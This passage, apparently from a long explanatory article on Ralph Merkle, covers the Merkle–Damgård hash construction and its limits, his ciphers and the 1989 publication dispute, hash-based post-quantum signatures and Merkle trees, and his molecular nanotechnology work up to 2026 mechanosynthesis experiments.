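Merkle had only part of this in 1979. His thesis applies f repeatedly and gives a version of the step-by-step argument, which he called a plausibility argument because he had no rigorous account of f. He padded short blocks with zeros and didn't include the message's length, so 010110 and 0101100 would have had the same hash. He added the length in *One Way Hash Functions and DES* (Merkle, 1990), also from CRYPTO '89, and proved that breaking the whole hash is at least as hard as breaking f.

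Ivan Damgård, of Aarhus University, independently presented a proof of a similar theorem at the same conference. He stated it in terms of complexity theory, for any collision-free function that shortens its input, and one of his examples used the knapsack problem. Merkle wanted to use DES, and measured security by counting operations. He set the output at 112 bits because with 56 bits, an attacker who hashed 2²⁸ messages (about 270 million) would probably find two with the same hash. The joint name is fair because Merkle had the construction a decade earlier and each man supplied a proof.

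### What the proof leaves open

The theorem covers only collisions. Suppose a server authenticates its messages by hashing a secret key followed by the message and attaching the result as a tag. The tag is the last Hᵢ, so an attacker who sees it and knows the length of the key and message can continue the hash from there. In this length-extension attack, he adds the original padding and some text of his own, runs the extra blocks through f, and gets a valid tag for the longer message without learning the key. The usual remedy, HMAC, hashes the result again with the key, so the attacker never sees a value from which he can continue.

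MD5, SHA-1 and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, all use the Merkle–Damgård construction. SHA-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2015, instead uses a "sponge", which Garfinkel describes as absorbing the input and then squeezing out the hash. Part of the sponge's internal state never appears in the output, so length-extension attacks fail. These attacks also fail against SHA-384, a shortened form of SHA-512 that leaves out part of the final value.

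The theorem also doesn't help when f itself is weak. Researchers found collisions in MD5 in 2004, and in 2017 Google published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, one with a blue banner and one with a red banner. The files have the same length and differ in 62 bytes. Once two messages of equal length reach the same intermediate value, anyone can add the same ending to both and their hashes will still match. Nobody has published a practical collision for SHA-256.

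### Khufu, Khafre and Snefru

Merkle also designed ciphers and a hash function after he joined Xerox PARC. DES was designed for hardware, but most computers had no encryption hardware and ran it in software. Merkle thought this made it 5 to 10 times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software.

He proposed two such ciphers in *A Software Encryption Function*. Khufu encrypts large amounts of data quickly, after a slow preparation in which it turns the key into tables of random-looking numbers. It splits each 64-bit block into halves, uses one byte of the first half to choose one of 256 table entries, and combines that entry with the second half. Then it rotates the first half, swaps the halves and repeats the process, usually for 16 rounds, with a new table after every eight. Khafre needs no preparation and suits short messages. Both ciphers and the hash function Snefru are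 named after Egyptian pharaohs, at the suggestion of a colleague, Dan Greene.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between inputs spread through a function, to find collisions in the two-pass version of Snefru within minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was also faster than brute force against the four-pass version. Merkle then recommended at least eight passes, which made Snefru much slower.

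By then the paper had become better known for a quarrel over its publication. On 13 July 1989 John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, posted the text on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Gilmore (1989) wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that Merkle had telephoned to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. By Gilmore's account, the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox if the paper came out. Gilmore had already begun selling printed copies for $10, and argued that this made the paper a published work, exempt from export controls.

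The others involved told it differently to Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. Xerox officials said that the NSA had reviewed the paper and asked the company not to publish it, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, called it a business decision that "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". His statement is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' account of the request, but that inconsistency doesn't establish the threat that Gilmore described. Merkle declined to comment, but wrote to the sites that had received the paper to say he disagreed with Gilmore's action. More than 8,000 sites had it by then. Xerox did not sue, and Merkle presented the designs himself at CRYPTO '90.

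### Signatures that should survive quantum computers

Hash-based signatures had little practical use for decades, because RSA and its successors have shorter signatures and let people sign any number of times with one key. The prospect of quantum computers has made hash-based signatures more attractive. On his home page, Merkle warns that quantum computers are likely within one or two decades and "would compromise all widely used public-key cryptosystems", including RSA and Diffie–Hellman key exchange. He adds that somebody might build one in secret. According to Verisign, a company that runs part of the internet's address system, he has also urged industry in a talk to deploy hash-based signatures now.

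The problems behind RSA and the key exchange have a repeating structure that a quantum computer can exploit with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. As far as anyone knows, a good hash function has no such structure. Grover's algorithm, the quantum search that defeats Merkle's puzzles, can still be used against a hash, but it only reduces the work of reversing a 256-bit hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be practical. Kudelski Security maintains that quantum computers will never find collisions faster than ordinary ones. That judgement applies to practical machines, since in theory a quantum algorithm with an enormous memory could find them in fewer steps.

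NIST has standardised two kinds of hash-based signature. In 2020 it approved LMS and XMSS, which are close to Merkle's original scheme. The IETF's *Internet Security vs. Quantum Computing* identifies slow key generation as the original scheme's main drawback, and explains that XMSS deals with it by arranging several trees in a hierarchy. Keys in an upper tree sign the roots of lower trees, so Alice can wait to build a lower tree until she needs it. But she must keep track of which keys she has used. If her computer fails and she restores an old backup, she may sign with the same key twice. The standards therefore suit careful, infrequent signers, such as manufacturers issuing firmware. The NSA, which had once wanted Merkle's cipher paper held back, has recommended LMS and XMSS for this purpose since 2022.

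SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in August 2024, removes the need to keep count. Its hierarchy has at least 2⁶³ places at the bottom, and the signer picks one in a way that looks random. The keys there can safely sign a few messages each, so an occasional repeat does no harm. Signatures are large, running from 7,856 bytes to nearly 50,000, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, the lattice-based standard that NIST expects most people to use. SLH-DSA is the fallback in case somebody finds a way to solve the lattice problems, and it appeals for the reason Merkle gave in 1979, which is that people need to trust only a hash function.

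### Certificates and cryptocurrencies

Merkle trees on their own are far more common than Merkle signatures. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate in which an authority vouches for the site's public key. A careless or compromised authority can issue a false certificate, so Chrome, Safari and, since 2025, Firefox require evidence that the certificate has gone into public logs. Each log is a Merkle tree whose root is signed by the log's operator. With a short list of hashes, anyone can check that a certificate is in the log, or that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. The operator can't remove an entry without changing the root.

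The next step may be to put the tree into the certificate itself. A connection today carries several signatures, each about 64 bytes with elliptic curves, and replacing them all with ML-DSA signatures would add many kilobytes. With Merkle Tree Certificates, which engineers from Google and Cloudflare are developing through the IETF, an authority gathers a large batch of certificates into a tree and signs only the root. Browsers fetch the roots in advance, and a website sends its certificate with the hashes that link it to one of those roots. For a batch of a million certificates, those hashes total 640 bytes. The design closely resembles the clearinghouse in Merkle's thesis. Cloudflare announced a trial with Chrome in October 2025.

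Bitcoin builds a Merkle tree from the transactions in each block. The block's 80-byte header contains the root, so a phone that stores only the headers can use a few hundred bytes of hashes to confirm that a block includes a payment. Bitcoin owners, however, authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge from the public key. Ethereum has the same weakness, and in 2025 Ethereum researchers proposed that the computers that validate its blocks switch to variants of XMSS.

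## Why did Merkle turn to molecular nanotechnology, and what has come of it?

Merkle's first job after Stanford was at Elxsi, where he managed compiler development. From 1988 he worked at Xerox PARC on both computer security, including his ciphers, and nanotechnology. By 1995 nanotechnology had become his main focus, and an interviewer asked him that year whether he was still busy with public-key systems. The only reason he gave for the change was that he had concluded nanotechnology would have a major impact on the future of Western civilization, which he broadened to the world when the interviewer questioned the phrase.

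In 1999 he moved to Zyvex, a start-up near Dallas, to lead its nanotechnology research. On 8 September 2003 he became director of Georgia Tech's Information Security Center, returning to what he called his "first loves of computer security and cryptography". After moving back to California in 2006, he joined the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a non-profit body, and taught at Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology. His home page lists his current roles as fellow of the institute, co-founder of the Nanofactory Collaboration (a research effort he began with Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist) and director of Alcor, but does not list a role at Singularity University.

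Alcor practises cryonics, the preservation of people in liquid nitrogen after legal death. Merkle has been a member since 1989 and a director since 1998, and he expects nanotechnology to make it possible to repair and revive the people preserved. The home page also promotes his "DAO Democracy", in which citizens would rate their own well-being every year and prediction markets would identify the laws most likely to raise it.

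### Removing one hydrogen atom

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Mechanosynthesis instead forms chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into place, so that their position determines which atoms react. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to found the field, argued that machines working this way could build strong, stiff objects out of diamond. Merkle spent much of the 1990s on the chemistry this would need.

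Each carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four others. A carbon atom at the surface has a spare bond, which a hydrogen atom usually fills, leaving the surface unreactive. To add carbon at a chosen spot, a machine must first remove the hydrogen there.

*Theoretical studies of a hydrogen abstraction tool for nanotechnology* (Musgrave, Perry, Merkle and Goddard, 1991) proposed a tip for removing hydrogen atoms from diamond. The tip consists of two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. One is fixed to a handle, and the other has an unpaired electron where a hydrogen atom would normally be bonded, which makes the tip a radical. It binds hydrogen more strongly than diamond does, so when it comes close enough, a hydrogen atom moves from the diamond to the tip.

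They used quantum chemistry to calculate the energy barrier, which is the energy needed to start the transfer. They modeled the tip as the acetylene radical, the same pair of carbon atoms without the handle, and tested it against five small molecules. For ordinary hydrogen gas, methane and benzene, the barrier was under 7.7 kilocalories per mole, or about a third of an electronvolt per molecule, which thermal vibration at room temperature should supply. It was zero for isobutane, the most relevant of the five because its central carbon is bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen, much like a carbon on a diamond surface. The barrier was higher only for acetylene, where the bond that breaks is the same kind as the bond that forms, so the transfer releases no energy.

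The calculation modeled only small free molecules, with no handle, diamond or machine. In 2006, Merkle and other chemists published more exact calculations that put the barrier below 3 kilocalories per mole for hydrogen on most kinds of carbon.

Merkle and the chemist Stephen Walch shared the 1998 Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology for theory. They won it for computer modelling of molecular tools for atomically precise reactions, though neither man had built such a tool. The prize was awarded by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and had held its fourth and fifth conferences with Merkle as chair. It is therefore better evidence of his standing among supporters of the idea than among chemists.

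### From one arm to a billion

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single tool placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of diamond, so the scheme is useless without an enormous number of tools and some way to combine what they make.

In 1997, Merkle described a way to combine small parts into large ones, called convergent assembly. Eight small cubes make one cube twice as wide, eight of those make the next size up, and so on. Thirty doublings multiply the width by about a billion, from a nanometre to a metre. If an arm half as long completes its work in half the time, each stage takes half as long as the one after it, so the whole series takes less than twice as long as the last stage. But the process still needs a way to make the first blocks, and a cubic metre contains 10²⁷ cubic nanometres.

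In 2001, while Merkle was at Zyvex, he and four co-authors described exponential assembly, a way for robotic arms to build more robotic arms. One small arm on a surface picks up parts laid out in known positions and assembles a second arm on a facing surface. The two arms make two more, the four make four more, and after 30 rounds there are about a billion. The arms are far simpler than anything that reproduces in nature because they don't have to make or find their own parts.

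Machines that copy themselves raise the fear that they might escape and keep copying. Merkle proposed the "broadcast architecture" in papers from the 1990s to address this. A central computer sends instructions to all the machines at once, for example as pressure waves in the surrounding fluid. Each machine stores only the few instructions it is carrying out, unlike a living cell, which carries its own instructions in its DNA. A machine outside the range of the broadcast therefore can't copy itself or do anything else. The design also makes the machines smaller and lets the operator switch them to a new product by changing the broadcast.

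The argument is sound for accidents but weaker against malice, because the safety depends on the designer's choice. A malicious designer could give the machines a memory so that they could operate without the broadcast. Whoever controls the broadcast also controls every machine receiving it.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these plans was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first was that a chemical reaction involves perhaps 5 to 15 atoms around the ones that bond. A machine that controlled them all would need many fingers, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit into a space a nanometre wide. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom that bonds to a tool well enough to be carried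 may not come off in the right place.

Merkle, Drexler, Freitas and five others replied through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing that year. Their main example was the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by joining smaller molecules in a programmed order. The ribosome is made of atoms and has neither problem, so they asked why difficulties that Smalley called fundamental should stop artificial machines but not biological ones.

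The reply shows that the objections don't hold for all molecular machines, since some build things to a plan without a finger for every atom. But it doesn't show that anybody can do the same with diamond in a vacuum, and Smalley pressed this point in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that the chemistry available in water can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a cryonics website, Drexler answered that he had never proposed to grip atoms one by one. His machines would position reactive groups already bonded to a tool, and geometry and restricted motion would determine how the groups reacted.

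Whether that works depends on the particular reactions, and Merkle and Freitas began listing them. In 2003 they proposed a tool for placing carbon atoms two at a time. It holds the pair by bonds to germanium, which are weaker than bonds between carbon atoms, so the pair should stay on the diamond when the tool pulls away. The design directly addresses the sticky-finger objection, though it was still only a calculation at the time.

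Five years later, Freitas and Merkle (2008) described a complete set of nine tools in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The three main tools remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place pairs of carbon atoms. The set uses only carbon, hydrogen and germanium, supplied by four simple gases. Freitas and Merkle analysed 1,620 structures and arranged the reactions into 65 sequences with 328 steps. They also examined 354 side reactions that might spoil these sequences. In theory, the nine tools can build diamond surfaces of any size, restore themselves after use and make copies of the whole set. Freitas and Merkle expected the reactions to be highly reliable at 80 kelvins (about −193 °C) and moderately reliable at room temperature.

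### What experiments have shown

Laboratory work on moving single atoms began well before this. The scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. In the 1990s researchers began using such currents to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used mechanical contact alone to lift single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. But an ordinary tip is a poor chemical tool, because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change at every touch.

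CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got round this by reversing the microscope. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, put the tools on the flat surface and used the probe, a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across, as the thing to be worked on. Merkle and Freitas are among the authors. To remove a hydrogen atom, the team did the following:

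1. They scattered tool molecules over a silicon surface. Each is a small cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom. It stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap.
2. They raised the voltage until the iodine came off. This exposed the same kind of radical that Merkle and his colleagues had modelled in 1991.
3. They lined the molecule up with one chosen hydrogen atom on the probe and set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction.
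4. They brought the two surfaces 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer together, pulled them apart and took a new image, then tried again 50 picometres deeper until the image changed.

In the example they describe in detail, the hydrogen crossed over at a separation of 350 picometres. The procedure removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations explain why the reaction works without heat. At a wider separation it faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, but the barrier shrinks and then disappears as the surfaces approach. The experiment supports the idea behind the 1991 tool, although it removed hydrogen from silicon rather than diamond.

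*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, adding atoms. Working at 4 kelvins, the team first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface with voltage pulses. They then pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the gap at zero voltage and withdrew it. The pair stayed behind in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers wrote an X on the silicon with nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

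They also delivered a second pair to the same spot, where it joined the first to form a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. Making two of these chains side by side takes four operations, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four should succeed about 70% of the time. That is remarkable for single-molecule chemistry but far less reliable than manufacturing would require, since even with 97% success per operation, a sequence of 100 would run without error only about once in 20 attempts.

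These results bear directly on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Simple calculations had not made clear whether the tool would release the carbon. They put the carbon's bond to the tool's germanium at 5.200 electronvolts and its new bond to silicon at 5.139, a difference that slightly favored the carbon staying on the tool. A fuller simulation of the tool and surface together predicted the transfer, and in practice the germanium bond usually broke first.

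The preparation of the surface mattered as much as the tool. On bare silicon, with no hydrogen to restrain the other atoms, the same tool left its pair of carbon atoms behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the rest it pulled out a silicon atom instead. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the tool to remove silicon deliberately. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which binds the pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and all 100 at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. (A run of 100 successes is still compatible with a true rate as low as 96%.) They used it to remove about ten atoms, leaving an L-shaped pit. At another site, they noticed that one operation had left a stray silicon atom and removed it with the next.

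*Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these systems. That seems right, although the commentary comes from people who are counting on nanotechnology to revive the dead. A tool can carry a reactive group to a chosen site, bond it there and let go, and a chemist can change what the tool does by altering one or two of its features. Smalley's doubt about the range of possible products still stands, because the longest carbon chain so far has four atoms and no one in these experiments has built diamond. Each tool molecule also works only once, so the operator must move to a fresh one, whereas the 2008 toolset depends on tools that can be restored.

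Both 2026 papers credit Merkle with helping to conceive the work and raise money for it, but he did not carry out the experiments. Some of the money came from the Canadian government. The company wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and keeps the underlying data proprietary, so outsiders must judge the results largely from the published images and counts.

### Ten watts

Merkle has meanwhile continued to design devices that no one can yet make. In *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, Merkle, Freitas and Allis (2025) described a switch for electric current made of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms. They estimated that it could switch in about 100 femtoseconds, or 10 trillion times a second. A computer the size of a sugar cube would hold 10¹⁸ of these switches, but they note that cooling it "would be challenging" because at full speed it would give off as much energy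 as the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds.

They therefore slowed it down a millionfold. By their figures, the cube would then need only 10 watts and still perform 10²⁵ switching operations a second. Each operation would use 10⁻²⁴ joules, about 4,000 times less than the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. Ordinary logic can't run on so little energy, because erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. The estimate therefore assumes reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and which Merkle has studied since the early 1990s. The design exists only as a calculation, and it needs more than 400 times as many atoms as the X on silicon has carbon atoms.

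In a 1989 article for the Foresight Institute's newsletter, Merkle had used energy in a similar way to estimate the computing power of the human brain. The brain consumes about 25 watts, and he assumed that 10 of them go to useful computation. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and he estimated that each jump uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing 10 watts by that figure gives 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

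To convert jumps into operations, he needed to know how often an impulse crosses a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell affects another. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels roughly 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, because each takes about a millisecond. That is about one synapse per millimetre, so the brain performs around 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations a second.

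Merkle compared this with two other methods. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gave about 10¹⁶ operations a second, while scaling up from the known workings of the retina gave between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. The energy method's advantage is that it sets an upper limit on how many signals the brain can send, whatever they are for. But it can't show how much computing each signal does, and a synapse operation may be worth much more or much less than one step in a computer.
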